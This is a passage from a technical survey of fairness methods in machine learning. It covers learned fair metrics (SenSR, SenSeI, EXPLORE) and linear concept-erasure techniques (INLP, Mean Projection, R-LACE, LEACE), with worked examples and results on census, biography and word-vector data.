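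The more common approach, *group fairness*, compares statistics such as approval rates between groups. Weber, Botros and colleagues (2020) show in *Black Loans Matter* how a lender can pass such a comparison and still discriminate. Their hypothetical lender accepts 80% of one type of Black applicant and 20% of another, but 60% and 40% of white applicants of the same two types. If the types are equally common, the acceptance rate is 50% for both races. Individual fairness rules this out, because applicants of the same type differ only in race.

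Individual fairness depends on d_x, the *fair metric*, which should ignore differences that are irrelevant to the decision. Dwork and colleagues left the choice of metric to regulators or civil rights organisations. According to Mukherjee, Yurochkin and colleagues in *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data* (2020), most tasks still had no accepted metric, so practitioners dismissed individual fairness as impractical.

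### From a classifier to a metric

Yurochkin, Bower and Sun (2019), in *Training Individually Fair ML Models with Sensitive Subspace Robustness*, learn the metric from people whose sensitive attribute is on record. They fit a softmax regression, which extends the logistic probe to any number of categories. Each category l has a weight vector a_l and an offset b_l, and the probability that a person x belongs to it is

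P(l | x) = exp(a_l·x + b_l) / Σₘ exp(aₘ·x + bₘ)

Dividing the probabilities of two categories and taking the logarithm gives (a_l − aₘ)·x + (b_l − bₘ). If x changes in a way that is orthogonal to all the weight vectors, none of these ratios changes, so the classifier's prediction stays the same. Every difference that the classifier can detect therefore has a component in the span of the weight vectors. Yurochkin and colleagues take this span as the sensitive subspace. With P as the matrix that projects onto it, the fair metric is

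d(x₁, x₂)² = (x₁ − x₂)ᵀ(I − P)(x₁ − x₂)

This is the ordinary squared distance after projecting out the subspace. For a numeric attribute such as age, the coefficients of an ordinary regression replace the weight vectors. Only learning the metric requires attribute labels, and a small labelled sample can be enough.

For example, suppose an employer describes applicants by three numbers on a common scale: time spent on career breaks, weekly hours in the last job, and years of education. A gender classifier has the weight vector w = (0.8, −0.6, 0), so longer breaks and shorter hours both raise the predicted probability of "woman". Applicant A is at (0, 0, 1) and applicant B is at (0.8, −0.6, 1). They differ by exactly w, so their fair distance is zero, although their ordinary distance is 1. An individually fair model must give them the same score. Applicant C, at (0, 0, 2), differs from A only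 in having more education, so their fair distance is still 1. Applicant D, at (0, −1, 1), differs from A only in hours. This difference has a component of 0.6 along w, which the fair distance ignores, and the rest has length 0.8, so their fair distance is 0.8.

### Training with the metric

The training method of Yurochkin and colleagues, *SenSR* (sensitive subspace robustness), imitates an experiment on discrimination in which researchers send employers similar résumés under different names. The method repeats three steps:

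1. For each training example x, search for an altered version x* on which the model makes a larger error, with a penalty of λ times the squared fair distance between x and x*. Changes inside the sensitive subspace cost nothing.
2. Adjust λ to keep the average squared distance within a small budget ε.
3. Update the model to reduce its error on the altered examples, using the original labels.

*SenSeI* (Yurochkin and Sun, 2020) changes this scheme by comparing the output for x* with the output for x, whereas SenSR compares it with the correct label. The method minimises L(h) + ρR(h), where L is the usual average error and R is the largest average difference in outputs that the search can produce within the budget. A model that gives everyone the same answer has R = 0, so only L penalises inaccuracy, and ρ sets the balance between the two terms.

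SenSR and SenSeI penalise large changes in a model's output over small fair distances. Projecting out the sensitive subspace and training as usual is simpler, and gives identical outputs for people at fair distance zero, but the output can still change sharply when a small difference remains between people after the projection.

### Results on income data

Both methods were tested on Adult, a standard dataset of US census records. After cleaning, it covers 45,222 people, and the task is to predict whether each earned at least $50,000 a year. In the data, 31% of the men and 11% of the women earned that much.

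Deleting the gender column would not remove gender from these records. In *Individually Fair Gradient Boosting* (2021), Vargo, Yurochkin and colleagues report that a logistic regression predicted gender from the other columns with nearly 80% accuracy. Always guessing "man" would be right 67% of the time, so the classifier improves on that by about 13 percentage points. Much of its weight is on the entries for "husband" and "wife", which reveal the gender of almost everyone they apply to.

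Yurochkin and colleagues used three sensitive directions: the gender column, the race column, and the weight vector of a classifier that predicts gender from the remaining columns. Yurochkin and Sun used the same three. The table shows averages over ten random splits of the data.

| Method | Balanced accuracy | Spouse consistency | Gender and race consistency | Gender gap | Race gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
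| Ordinary network | 82.9% | 0.848 | 0.865 | 0.179 | 0.089 |
| Projection | 82.7% | 0.868 | 1.000 | 0.145 | 0.064 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 81.5% | 0.807 | 0.841 | 0.082 | 0.070 |
| SenSR | 78.9% | 0.934 | 0.984 | 0.068 | 0.055 |
| SenSeI | 76.8% | 0.945 | 0.963 | 0.043 | 0.054 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on high earners and the accuracy on low earners. Spouse consistency is the share of people whose prediction stays the same when "husband" is changed to "wife" or the reverse. The gaps measure how much accuracy within each income class differs between groups. Adversarial debiasing is a group fairness method that trains a model against a second model that predicts the attribute from the first model's outputs.

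SenSR and SenSeI improved every fairness measure over the ordinary network but lowered balanced accuracy by 4 to 6 points. Adversarial debiasing narrowed the gender gap but made predictions depend more on whether a person was a husband or a wife. Projection had perfect gender and race consistency because it removes both columns, but it did little to improve spouse consistency.

SenSR's spouse consistency is weaker evidence that its fairness generalises than Yurochkin and colleagues suggest. They argue from the fact that none of the three directions directly encodes "husband" or "wife". But the learned gender direction has large weights on these two entries, as Vargo and colleagues note, so exchanging them adds little distance under the metric.

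The result also depends on the type of model. Vargo and colleagues adapted the approach to gradient boosting, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. A tree's output changes in jumps, so there is no gradient to guide the search for x*. Their method instead searches the training data for people who are close under the fair metric and on whom the model does badly. Ordinary boosted trees already had a spouse consistency of 0.942. Fair boosting raised it only to 0.944, narrowed the gender gap from 0.166 to 0.114, and lowered balanced accuracy from 84.4% to 81.5%.

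### One dataset, two sets of directions

In *Statistical Inference for Individual Fairness*, Maity, Xue and colleagues (2021) used the same data but chose the sensitive directions differently. They deleted the race and sex columns, trained one classifier to predict race and another to predict sex, and used both weight vectors as sensitive directions. In the earlier experiments, people who differed only in the race column were at distance zero, but differences in proxies for race still added to the distance unless they lay along the gender direction. With a learned race direction, the metric also ignores some of those proxy differences.

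No experiment shows how much this choice matters. Maity and colleagues also changed the network and the measure of group differences, so their results aren't directly comparable with the table. Descriptions of the directions are also sometimes inconsistent. Vargo and colleagues mention classifiers for both gender and race on Adult in their main text, but list a learned direction only for gender in their appendix.

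Maity and colleagues designed an audit that takes each person in a test set and spends 500 steps looking for a change to their data that increases the model's error but is small under the fair metric. The audit then averages the ratio of the new error to the old one and subtracts a margin for chance. The model counts as unfair if the result is above 1.25, a threshold adapted from the "four-fifths rule" in US employment guidelines.

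An ordinary network had an average audit score of 3.68 and failed the audit in all ten runs, although it did not use the race and sex columns. Projection reduced the score to 1.66 but still failed in nine runs, or eight when the audit counted wrong predictions instead. SenSR scored 1.02 and passed in every run. A group fairness method nearly eliminated the gender difference it targeted but had the worst audit score, 5.71.

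The failure of projection shows how much the result depends on the exact direction. The researchers learned the directions for projection from the training data and those for the audit from the test data. If the two subspaces had been identical, no change inside the audit's subspace could have affected the projected model. The audit must therefore have relied on the mismatch between them, or on small changes outside both. The comparison also favours SenSR, because its training closely resembles the audit.

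### Directions from comparable examples

A text about a person can be edited to change little but the person's gender. Yurochkin and Sun used a dataset of about 400,000 online biographies, where the task is to predict which of 28 occupations a person has. They swapped the male and female pronouns in each biography and computed representations of both versions with BERT, a language model from 2018. They then computed the sensitive directions without a classifier, as the top 25 singular vectors, or principal components, of the differences between the versions. Bolukbasi and colleagues computed principal components the same way for ten word pairs.

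Yurochkin and Sun don't explain why they chose 25 directions. One may be too few because the effect of a pronoun on BERT's representation depends on the surrounding text.

SenSeI raised the share of biographies with the same prediction after a gender swap from 94.2% to 97.7%. The gap between men and women in correct predictions fell from 0.120 to 0.086, and balanced accuracy barely changed (84.2% to 84.3%). But a simpler method without a metric, which penalises different outputs for the two versions of a biography, reached 97.4% and a gap of 0.087. Most of the gender gap remained with both methods. Swapping pronouns doesn't change what men and women write about themselves, so directions built from the swaps may miss that information.

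As with seed words, the choice of examples affects how far the debiasing generalises. Yurochkin and colleagues trained a network to classify words as positive or negative, then compared its scores for names common among Black and white Americans. The gap was 7.01 at first and 6.85 after the hard debiasing of Bolukbasi and colleagues. Their own method, SenSR, reduced it to 0.30 with 50 directions from a list of New York baby names, and to 0.11 with directions from the names used in the test. However, the second version did worse on a new comparison between sentences about Italian and Mexican food, with a gap of 1.11 compared with 0.23 for the first.

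### Learning from judgements, and lending

People can also judge directly which pairs are comparable. *EXPLORE*, a method by Mukherjee and colleagues, assumes that a person judges x₁ and x₂ comparable with probability 2/(1 + eᵈ), where d = (x₁ − x₂)ᵀΣ(x₁ − x₂). This probability is 1 at d = 0 and about 0.24 at d = 2. The method searches for the matrix Σ that makes the recorded answers most likely without allowing negative distances. Unlike I − P, Σ can reduce the importance of a direction without removing it.

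On Adult, SenSR did slightly better with an EXPLORE metric than with the three directions. With EXPLORE, balanced accuracy was 79.4%, spouse consistency was 0.966, and the gender and race gaps were 0.065 and 0.044. But the "judgements" came from a rule that, as Weber and colleagues describe it, treated people of different races in the same income class as comparable and people in different income classes as incomparable. If discrimination kept a qualified person's pay below $50,000, the rule treats that person as incomparable with an equally qualified person who earned more.

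Weber and colleagues recommend these metrics to banks. They propose that a bank's risk department, which may have attribute labels or estimates of them, should learn the metric and pass it to the developers, who would never see the labels. (Legal limits on collecting such labels are a separate problem.) They support this with the Adult results and have no loan data of their own.

Vargo and colleagues tested fair boosting on loans, using a German dataset of 1,000 people classified as good or bad credit risks. The sensitive attribute was age, and the sensitive directions were the age column and the coefficients of a regression that predicts age from the other columns. Compared with ordinary boosting, fair boosting reduced the accuracy gap between people under 25 and everyone else from 0.241 to 0.151, while balanced accuracy fell from 72.3% to 71.5%. The results are noisy because the dataset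 is small. The gap for ordinary boosting had a standard deviation of 0.109 across the ten splits, which is larger than the 0.090 reduction.

### Does the direction contain qualifications?

A classifier trained to predict gender gives weight to any feature that helps it do so, whether or not the feature is relevant to the decision. In the earlier example, the fair distance between applicants A and B is zero, although B worked shorter hours. If hours are a legitimate consideration, the metric forces the model to ignore this relevant difference.

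The metric can also ignore too little, because the weight vector need not match the mean difference. Suppose women in the example average 1 more than men on career breaks and the same on everything else. The classifier can still give weight to hours if hours and breaks are correlated. With w as before, the fair distance between the average woman and the average man is 0.6, not zero. Other proxies can also remain outside the subspace.

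Mukherjee and colleagues analysed the first problem for directions learned from comparable pairs. Let r be the smallest variance that the sensitive attributes cause along any of their directions, divided by the largest variance from all other sources. Their bound on the error in the metric contains the term

b = 1 / (r − 1)

More data does not reduce this term. When r is 5, b is 0.25, but when r is 2, b is 1. Two projections of this kind can't differ by more than 1, so the bound is then uninformative. The pairs must therefore differ much more in the sensitive attribute than in anything else. Pairs made by swapping pronouns probably meet this condition, but pairs of real applicants of different genders usually don't.

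Maity and colleagues simulated how a slightly wrong sensitive direction affects a fairness audit. They used one sensitive feature and one legitimate feature, and rotated the sensitive direction by 5 or 10 degrees towards the legitimate one. The audit still passed models that ignored the sensitive feature, except those that relied heavily on the legitimate feature, which it began to reject as unfair.

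A partial reply is that a metric only needs to capture what people already agree on. Mukherjee and colleagues argue that people agree more than they disagree about fairness in many applications, and that a metric can at least address the biases they agree on. They recommend learning directions from groups of examples when the members clearly differ only in sensitive ways, as names do, and using EXPLORE when people disagree. Vargo and colleagues are more cautious about their own metric, describing it as a heuristic approximation and saying it is "somewhat debatable" whether changing only someone's recorded gender produces an equivalent person.

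Changes in accuracy give mixed evidence about whether the directions contained information about qualifications. Projecting out the three Adult directions lowered a neural network's balanced accuracy by only 0.2 points, so either they contained little that was useful for predicting income or the remaining data also contained it. The same projection lowered the balanced accuracy of boosted trees by 5.7 points. Even a large drop would not prove that the directions contained information about qualifications, because the recorded incomes may themselves reflect discrimination.

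If an employer decides that hours are a legitimate qualification, it can leave them out of the gender classifier's inputs. The weight on hours is then zero, so differences in hours count in full in the fairness metric. But the model can treat men and women differently to the extent that their hours differ.

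## Repeated classifiers and the single-projection alternative, 2020 to 2022

Fair metrics use the weights of one gender classifier. After those weights are projected out, however, a new classifier can usually still learn to predict gender. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) therefore train a classifier, project out its weights, and repeat until a new classifier does no better than guessing. Two papers from 2022 showed that projecting out one well-chosen direction can replace all these rounds when the attribute has two categories.

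### Two definitions of linear guardedness

Ravfogel and colleagues define linear guardedness by accuracy, so no linear classifier may be more accurate than always guessing the most common category. With two groups of equal size, that guess is right 50% of the time.

A second definition uses the classifier's loss, the average penalty that training tries to reduce. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, write H(Z) for the lowest loss a linear classifier can reach on the attribute Z when it ignores the representation X, and H(Z | X) for the lowest loss when it uses X. The attribute is guarded up to a tolerance ε if

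H(Z) − H(Z | X) < ε

The two definitions can give different results. In a group of 90 men and 10 women, one entry of the representation might be 1 for every woman and half of the men, and 0 for the other men. Among the people with a 1, the 45 men outnumber the 10 women, so the most accurate rule is still to answer "man" for everyone, and gender is guarded by the accuracy definition. But a person with a 0 is certainly a man, and a person with a 1 has an 18% chance of being a woman, so a classifier that outputs probabilities can lower its loss by using the entry.

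### Iterative nullspace projection

The method of 2020 is called *iterative nullspace projection*, or INLP. For an attribute with two categories, it works as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the attribute, and scale its weight vector to length 1. Call the result w₁.
2. Project w₁ out of every representation by multiplying with P₁ = I − w₁w₁ᵀ.
3. Train a new classifier on the projected representations, and project out its weight vector w₂ as well.
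4. Repeat for a set number of rounds, or until a new classifier does no better than guessing the most common category.

The result is a single projection matrix that also works on new representations. (The *nullspace* of a classifier is the set of vectors whose dot product with its weights is zero. Step 2 moves every representation into it.)

Later rounds don't undo earlier ones. If a linear classifier starts from zero and learns by gradient descent, its weight vector is a weighted sum of its training examples. After the first round, all the examples are orthogonal to w₁, so w₂ is too. With two categories, n rounds therefore remove n different directions. If the attribute has more categories, each round can remove several.

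Ravfogel and colleagues also prove that one round changes the distance between two representations by at most the difference between their components along the removed direction. Two equally male-leaning words therefore stay as far apart as they were. The changes can still add up over dozens of rounds.

### Word vectors labelled by one pair

The first test used GloVe vectors for the 150,000 most common words. Ravfogel and colleagues projected these vectors onto the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she", then selected the 7,500 most male-leaning words, the 7,500 most female-leaning and 7,500 neutral ones. A linear classifier distinguished male-leaning from female-leaning words with 100% accuracy before INLP and 49.3% after 35 rounds of it. A neural network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%, because INLP only targets information that a linear classifier can find.

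They then repeated some of Gonen and Goldberg's tests. After INLP, the overlap between gender and two automatically formed clusters fell from 100% to 0.31%, a much better result than hard debiasing had achieved. The correlation between a profession's original gender leaning and that of its nearest neighbours fell less, from 0.852 to 0.734.

Learned directions also removed more gender information than hand-picked ones. A linear classifier predicted gender with 54.4% accuracy after ten rounds of INLP, compared with 80.7% after the differences between the ten word pairs of Bolukbasi and colleagues were removed. Ravfogel and colleagues conclude that gender is encoded in many subtle ways that are hard for people to imagine.

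The labels came from the vectors themselves, so the initial accuracy is 100% by construction, because "he" minus "she" is already a linear classifier that separates the two groups. The ten hand-picked differences include she–he, so removing them removes the quantity that defined the labels. The remaining 80.7% accuracy must come from other features correlated with that quantity. INLP had an advantage over the hand-picked pairs because it learned from the same kind of labels that the test used.

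"Gender" in this experiment therefore means association with one pair of pronouns. Many professions change from male-associated to female-associated, or the reverse, when another pair replaces she–he, and INLP learns such errors from its labels. It also learns topics such as sport, so removing everything that predicts the label removes some information about those topics. The labels don't include gender associations that the pronoun pair misses, so the experiment can't show how INLP affected them.

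### Biographies

The second test used the biography task from the SenSeI experiment, which covers 28 professions. Its labels are better because they give the gender of real people. The "gap" in the table is the difference between men and women in how often the classifier recognises members of a profession, combined over all professions as a root mean square. The last column gives the correlation between each profession's gap and its share of women.

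| Representation | Rounds | Profession accuracy | Gap | Correlation with share of women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 100 | 78.2% → 80.1% | 0.203 → 0.124 | 0.894 → 0.670 |
| Summed word vectors | 150 | 78.1% → 73.0% | 0.184 → 0.089 | 0.896 → 0.425 |
| BERT | 300 | 80.9% → 75.2% | 0.184 → 0.095 | 0.883 → 0.470 |

INLP cut the gap by about half for the two neural representations but lowered accuracy by more than 5 points. An earlier attempt, which deleted names and pronouns from the biographies, had only reduced the correlation for word vectors to 0.71, and INLP did better with them still in the text.

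In each round, the researchers trained the gender classifier on a single randomly chosen profession. Gender can be guarded across the whole dataset but still be predictable among nurses, for example. Attribute information that remains among examples with the same task label is called *conditional leakage*. It matters here because the gap compares men and women within a profession.

The later directions are hard to interpret. For the summed word vectors, the words closest to the first direction are "his" and "he" at one end and "herself" and "she" at the other. The second has "midwifery" and "feminist" at its female end. The tenth has the numbers 82 and 92 at its male end and "ASP.NET" and "Twilight" at its female end. Ravfogel and colleagues can't tell whether such directions reflect noise or real differences in how people write about men and women.

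They also argued that a linear final layer cannot use a guarded attribute. Ravfogel and colleagues corrected this in the 2022 paper on guardedness. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove the claim for decisions with two outcomes, but it fails for decisions with more, such as a choice among 28 professions. Suppose one group lies at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and the other at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), with equal numbers at each point. A logistic classifier can't lower its loss by using these vectors to predict the group. But a four-class classifier can learn which quadrant each point is in, and its answer reveals the group.

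### Why one probe is not enough

INLP needs many rounds because the best direction for predicting an attribute is usually not the best one for removing it. If we fit a linear probe by least squares, its weight vector is proportional to Σ⁻¹δ, where δ is the mean difference and Σ is the covariance matrix of all the data. Take

Σ = [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]] and δ = (1, 0)

The two groups' averages differ by 1 on the first entry and are equal on the second. Then Σ⁻¹δ is proportional to (1, −0.8), which is (0.78, −0.62) when scaled to length 1. The probe gives the second entry a large negative weight although the groups don't differ on it. The two entries rise and fall together, so subtracting some of the second cancels variation in the first that is unrelated to the group, which makes the prediction more accurate.

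Now project this direction out. The part of the mean difference that remains is

(1, 0) − 0.78 × (0.78, −0.62) = (0.39, 0.49)

which has a length of 0.62. So more than half of the distance between the groups is still there. Projecting out the mean difference itself leaves none.

If the groups are equally large and normally distributed with the same covariance, the best linear classifier is right 93% of the time before we remove anything, 60% after we remove the probe's direction, and 50% after we remove the mean difference. INLP would need a second round, which would delete everything left in the vectors because they have only two entries. Removing the mean difference leaves the second entry unchanged.

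The two directions coincide when the entries are uncorrelated and have equal variance, but real representations are rarely like that.

### Mean Projection

Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, proposed Mean Projection, which removes the mean difference directly. They also note that the support vector machines often used in INLP depend mainly on the examples near the boundary between the groups, so their weights may not reflect where most of the examples lie.

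They repeated the 2020 experiments with both methods. Except in the first row of the table, INLP ran for 35 rounds on the word vectors and 300 on BERT.

| Measure | Original | INLP | Mean Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, two groups | 100% | 50.5% (14 rounds) | 50.6% (1 direction) |
| Small neural network, two groups | – | 85.0% | 81.6% |
| Changed neighbours of 40 random words (of 120) | – | 43 | 8 |
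| Agreement with human similarity ratings | 0.373 | 0.489 | 0.385 |
| Names with career and family (WEAT) | 0.738 | 0.008 | 0.173 |
| Names with mathematics and art (WEAT) | 0.584 | 0.084 | 0.191 |
| Names with science and art (WEAT) | 0.467 | −0.310 | 0.110 |
| Gap between men and women, BERT biographies | 0.153 | 0.065 | 0.087 |

Removing one direction with Mean Projection hid gender from a linear classifier as well as 14 rounds of INLP did, and it changed the rest of the word embeddings much less. For example, the nearest neighbours of "james" were originally "john", "william" and "thomas". Mean Projection kept them, while INLP replaced them with "jassie", "nightfire" and "perse".

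INLP scored better on the similarity ratings, on two of the three WEAT tests and on the BERT gap. Ravfogel and colleagues had already noticed the improvement in similarity and guessed that words have a large gender component that people ignore when they judge similarity. But the similarity score rose mainly between rounds 8 and 14, when most of the linear gender information was already gone.

To check this, Haghighatkhah and colleagues applied Mean Projection once, then removed 34 random directions, and repeated the procedure 500 times. The average similarity score was 0.478, and INLP's 0.489 was within the range of these runs. Removing random directions alone brought the average to 0.447. So most of the improvement comes from having fewer dimensions, regardless of which ones are removed. Mean Projection followed by random projections also produced WEAT scores similar to INLP's. The researchers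 conclude that INLP's extra rounds are unlikely to remove subtler forms of gender bias. This is convincing for the word vectors, but they did not run the same check on the biographies, so INLP's smaller gap with BERT remains unexplained.

The biography experiment also used more than one projection. Mean Projection removed one direction for each of the 28 professions, still far fewer than 300. With word counts, the reported gap fell from 0.182 to 0.001, compared with 0.111 for INLP. The 0.001 is hard to believe, because the test set has about 3,500 biographies per profession on average, and chance alone would normally produce a gap of more than 0.01.

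#### Outliers

A few extreme examples can shift a mean a long way. Suppose all ten members of one group are at 0, and the other group has nine members at 1 and one at −9. Both means are 0, so there is no mean difference to remove, yet a threshold at 0.5 classifies 19 of the 20 members correctly.

This attribute is guarded under the loss definition, which *LEACE* (2023) proved is equivalent to the groups having equal means. A logistic classifier trained on these 20 people would learn a weight of zero. The attribute is not guarded under the accuracy definition, so equal means are not enough for someone who wants to rule out every linear threshold, not only the classifiers that ordinary training finds.

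Haghighatkhah and colleagues therefore describe a second method, which replaces each mean with a *Tukey median*, a point chosen so that any line or plane through it leaves as many of the group's examples as possible on both sides. They prove that projecting out the difference between the two medians forces every linear classifier to make a minimum number of errors. That minimum is only 25 errors for two groups of 7,500 words, with each word represented by 300 numbers. They also prove that for some datasets no single projection can do noticeably better. The median is very slow to compute in so many dimensions, so they recommend Mean Projection in practice.

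### Removal as a game

The other route to a single direction was to change the objective. In INLP, each classifier looks for the direction that predicts best, and nothing in the procedure looks for the direction whose removal hurts prediction most. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, set this up as a game between two players. One chooses the weights θ of a linear predictor to make the loss small. The other chooses a projection P that removes k directions, to make the loss large:

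min over θ, max over P of Σₙ ℓ(yₙ, g(θᵀPxₙ))

Here ℓ is the loss, yₙ is the attribute of example n, and g converts the score into a prediction.

For least-squares regression, the game has an exact solution with k = 1, which is to remove the direction Xᵀy, the covariance between the representations and the attribute. After that, the best predictor does no better than always predicting the average of y. INLP instead first removes the direction of the best regression weights, (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy, which generally differs from Xᵀy, just as Σ⁻¹δ differs from δ in the worked example. When the attribute has two categories and the data are centred, Xᵀy is a multiple of the mean difference, so the solution of the game is Mean Projection.

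There is no such formula for logistic classifiers, so Ravfogel and colleagues search for the projection numerically. A projection matrix has only zeros and ones as eigenvalues, which makes a gradual search difficult. Their method, *R-LACE*, allows eigenvalues in between as long as they add up to the right total. It alternates between improving the classifier and improving the matrix, then rounds the matrix to a true projection at the end. Because the search doesn't converge smoothly, they regularly train a new classifier and keep the matrix on which it performs worst.

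On GloVe vectors, removing one direction with R-LACE reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender to close to 50%. INLP had not reached that level after removing 20 directions. Haghighatkhah and colleagues needed only 14 rounds of INLP with the same kind of word labels, so these counts depend on training details. Nonlinear classifiers still predicted gender with more than 90% accuracy after R-LACE.

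The next table shows results for the biography task, using BERT representations compressed to 300 numbers each. Always guessing the more common gender would give the right answer 53.5% of the time.

| Method | Directions removed | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 99.3% | 79.1% | 0.145 |
| INLP | 1 | 99.0% | 79.1% | 0.137 |
| R-LACE | 1 | 52.5% | 78.9% | 0.109 |
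| INLP | 100 | 53.2% | 71.9% | 0.099 |
| R-LACE | 100 | 52.8% | 77.3% | 0.102 |

Removing the first probe's weight vector lowered gender accuracy by only 0.3 points. Removing one direction chosen by R-LACE reduced gender accuracy to the level of guessing and lowered profession accuracy by 0.3 points. INLP had to remove about 100 directions to get the same effect, which lowered profession accuracy by 7 points.

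These results change what the number of INLP rounds means. In 2020, the researchers took it as evidence that the "gender subspace" consists of dozens to hundreds of directions. But if one direction is enough, the other rounds were mostly making up for the choice of the first. One direction is also enough in the earlier example, where "nurse" (1, 1) and "nanny" (0.8, 1) remained separate from "carpenter" (−1, −1) and "builder" (−0.8, −1) after the first entry was removed. The mean difference between the two groups is (1.8, 2), and projecting it out mixes them completely, though it still removes information about the work.

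In the table, removing one direction made gender unreadable to a linear classifier but left three quarters of the gap in treatment between men and women. When the researchers trained BERT on the profession task before applying R-LACE, the gap fell only from 0.123 to 0.117. Conditional leakage may partly explain this, because hiding gender across the whole dataset may not hide it within each profession. Ravfogel and colleagues say the connection between how readable gender is and the size of the gap is "not clear cut".

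### When to stop

INLP is meant to stop when a new classifier does no better than guessing, but people often fix the number of rounds in advance. Ravfogel and colleagues call their own choice "somehow arbitrary" in an experiment on tweets. For R-LACE, the recommendation is to use the smallest number of directions, k, that makes the loss as large as possible. Mean Projection doesn't require this choice, since the number of categories determines the number of directions.

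Accuracy is also misleading when measured on the data used to compute the projection. In *What Happens to a Dataset Transformed by a Projection-based Concept Removal Method?*, Johansson (2024) applied INLP to whole datasets of product reviews and then tried to predict the removed label by cross-validation, training on part of the data and testing on the rest. Accuracy fell far below chance, in some cases to nearly zero. This is a sign that the projected data contains information about the label, because reversing the predictions would make most of them correct.

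The reason is easiest to see with Mean Projection, which gives both groups the same mean, say 0. Suppose one group has only two examples, at 2 and −2. If we hold out the example at 2, its group's mean becomes −2, while the other group's mean is still 0. The held-out example is now closer to the other group's mean, so a classifier that picks the nearest mean gets it wrong. Johansson proves that this classifier never gets a held-out example clearly right. Examples in the projected dataset also tend to lie near examples with the opposite label, and a program that groups dissimilar examples together could often recover the original labels perfectly. This worked even when the data started as random numbers unrelated to the labels.

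The effect is strongest when there are many more dimensions than examples. A simple remedy is to compute the projection on one part of the data and apply and test it on another. But the effect means that publishing a projected dataset is not a safe way to hide who belongs to which group.

### What many directions remove

INLP lowers accuracy most when the attribute is correlated with the task. Ravfogel and colleagues tested this on tweets by speakers of African American English and Standard American English, where the task was to tell happy tweets from sad ones. When each group wrote half of the tweets in each class, INLP lowered accuracy from 76% to 75% and the gap between the groups from 0.19 to 0.16. When speakers of African American English wrote 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones, INLP lowered the gap from 0.45 to 0.15, but accuracy fell from 84% to 67%.

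Choosing the mean difference doesn't solve this problem. With the 80–20 split, the difference between the two groups' means contains 60% of the difference between happy and sad tweets, if the effects of dialect and mood add together. *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (2023) addresses this with a second stopping test. The method estimates directions for the attribute and the task together, and removes a direction only if it predicts the attribute better than it predicts the task. Stopping early is also risky, because *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) found that a partly cleaned representation can lead a retrained classifier to rely on the attribute more than before.

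A comparison with random directions shows how much of the accuracy loss is specific to the attribute. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, removed grammatical information from BERT and measured how well it still predicted words. The unchanged model predicted 94.1% of words correctly. INLP removed 240 directions to erase 12 broad parts of speech, which lowered accuracy to 73.0%. Removing 240 random directions lowered it to 90.2%. Mean Projection needed 12 directions and lowered accuracy to 86.9%, while removing 12 random directions had almost no effect.

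With 41 types of grammatical relation, INLP removed 779 directions and accuracy fell to 8.7%. Removing the same number of random directions lowered it further, to 4.7%, which is unsurprising because BERT's vectors typically have only 768 numbers. The researchers then gave the model the correct grammatical labels as extra input. Accuracy recovered to 96.8% after Mean Projection but only to 87.1% after INLP, so INLP had also destroyed information that the labels couldn't replace. They recommend trying Mean Projection first. INLP is still popular, and they counted 125 papers since 2024 that cite it without mentioning either of the alternatives they tested.

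## Removing an attribute by equalising group means, 2023 to 2026

Mean Projection gives two groups the same average representation, and in the 2022 experiments this stopped linear classifiers from distinguishing them. The 2023 paper *LEACE* ("least-squares concept erasure") proves that equal averages are necessary and sufficient for linear guardedness, and derives the smallest change that produces them. Researchers have since worked on two remaining problems. Nonlinear classifiers can still recover the attribute, and removing it can reduce performance on any task correlated with it.

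### Why equal means are enough

According to the theorem, which uses the loss definition of guardedness, equal mean representations across all groups are necessary and sufficient to prevent any linear classifier from achieving a lower loss than a constant guess. This holds for every convex loss, including logistic loss and squared error.

Suppose first that the group means are equal. A linear classifier's average score in a group is the score it gives to the group's mean, so the average score is the same in every group. If the loss is convex, giving everyone this average score does not raise the average loss, so the classifier does no better than a constant guess.

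Suppose the means of two groups differ by δ, and a logistic classifier starts at the best constant guess, with all weights at zero. The gradient of its loss with respect to the weights is minus the covariance between the representation and the attribute. That covariance equals p(1 − p)δ, where p is one group's share of the data. If δ isn't zero, moving the weights a small step along δ lowers the loss, so the attribute isn't guarded.

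A transformation x′ = Px + b therefore guards a binary attribute exactly when Pδ = 0, so only one direction has to be removed. For an attribute with k categories, the differences between the group means span at most k − 1 dimensions, so at most k − 1 directions have to be removed.

### Changing the vectors as little as possible

The condition Pδ = 0 settles what happens to the mean difference but leaves open where all other vectors go. Mean Projection moves each vector to the nearest point perpendicular to δ, although guardedness doesn't require the vectors to end up there. LEACE instead chooses the P with the smallest average squared change:

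x′ = x − W⁺QW(x − μ)

Here μ is the mean of all the data, and the calculation has three steps:

1. Subtract μ and *whiten* the data with the matrix W = (Σ^½)⁺, which rescales and mixes the entries until every direction has variance 1 and no two perpendicular directions are correlated. (The sign ⁺ stands for the inverse, or the nearest equivalent if a matrix has none.)
2. Use the orthogonal projection Q to pick out the part of the whitened vector that covaries with the attribute.
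3. Undo the whitening with W⁺ and subtract the result from x.

LEACE whitens the data first because correlated entries carry information about each other. In whitened data, the part that Q picks out is uncorrelated with the rest, so LEACE subtracts nothing that could have been predicted from the rest.

For two groups, and a Σ that has an inverse, the formula simplifies to

x′ = x − [w·(x − μ) / w·δ] δ, where w = Σ⁻¹δ

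The vector w is the weight vector of the least-squares probe, so LEACE uses both standard candidates for an attribute's direction. It subtracts a multiple of the mean difference from each representation, and the probe's weights determine that multiple.

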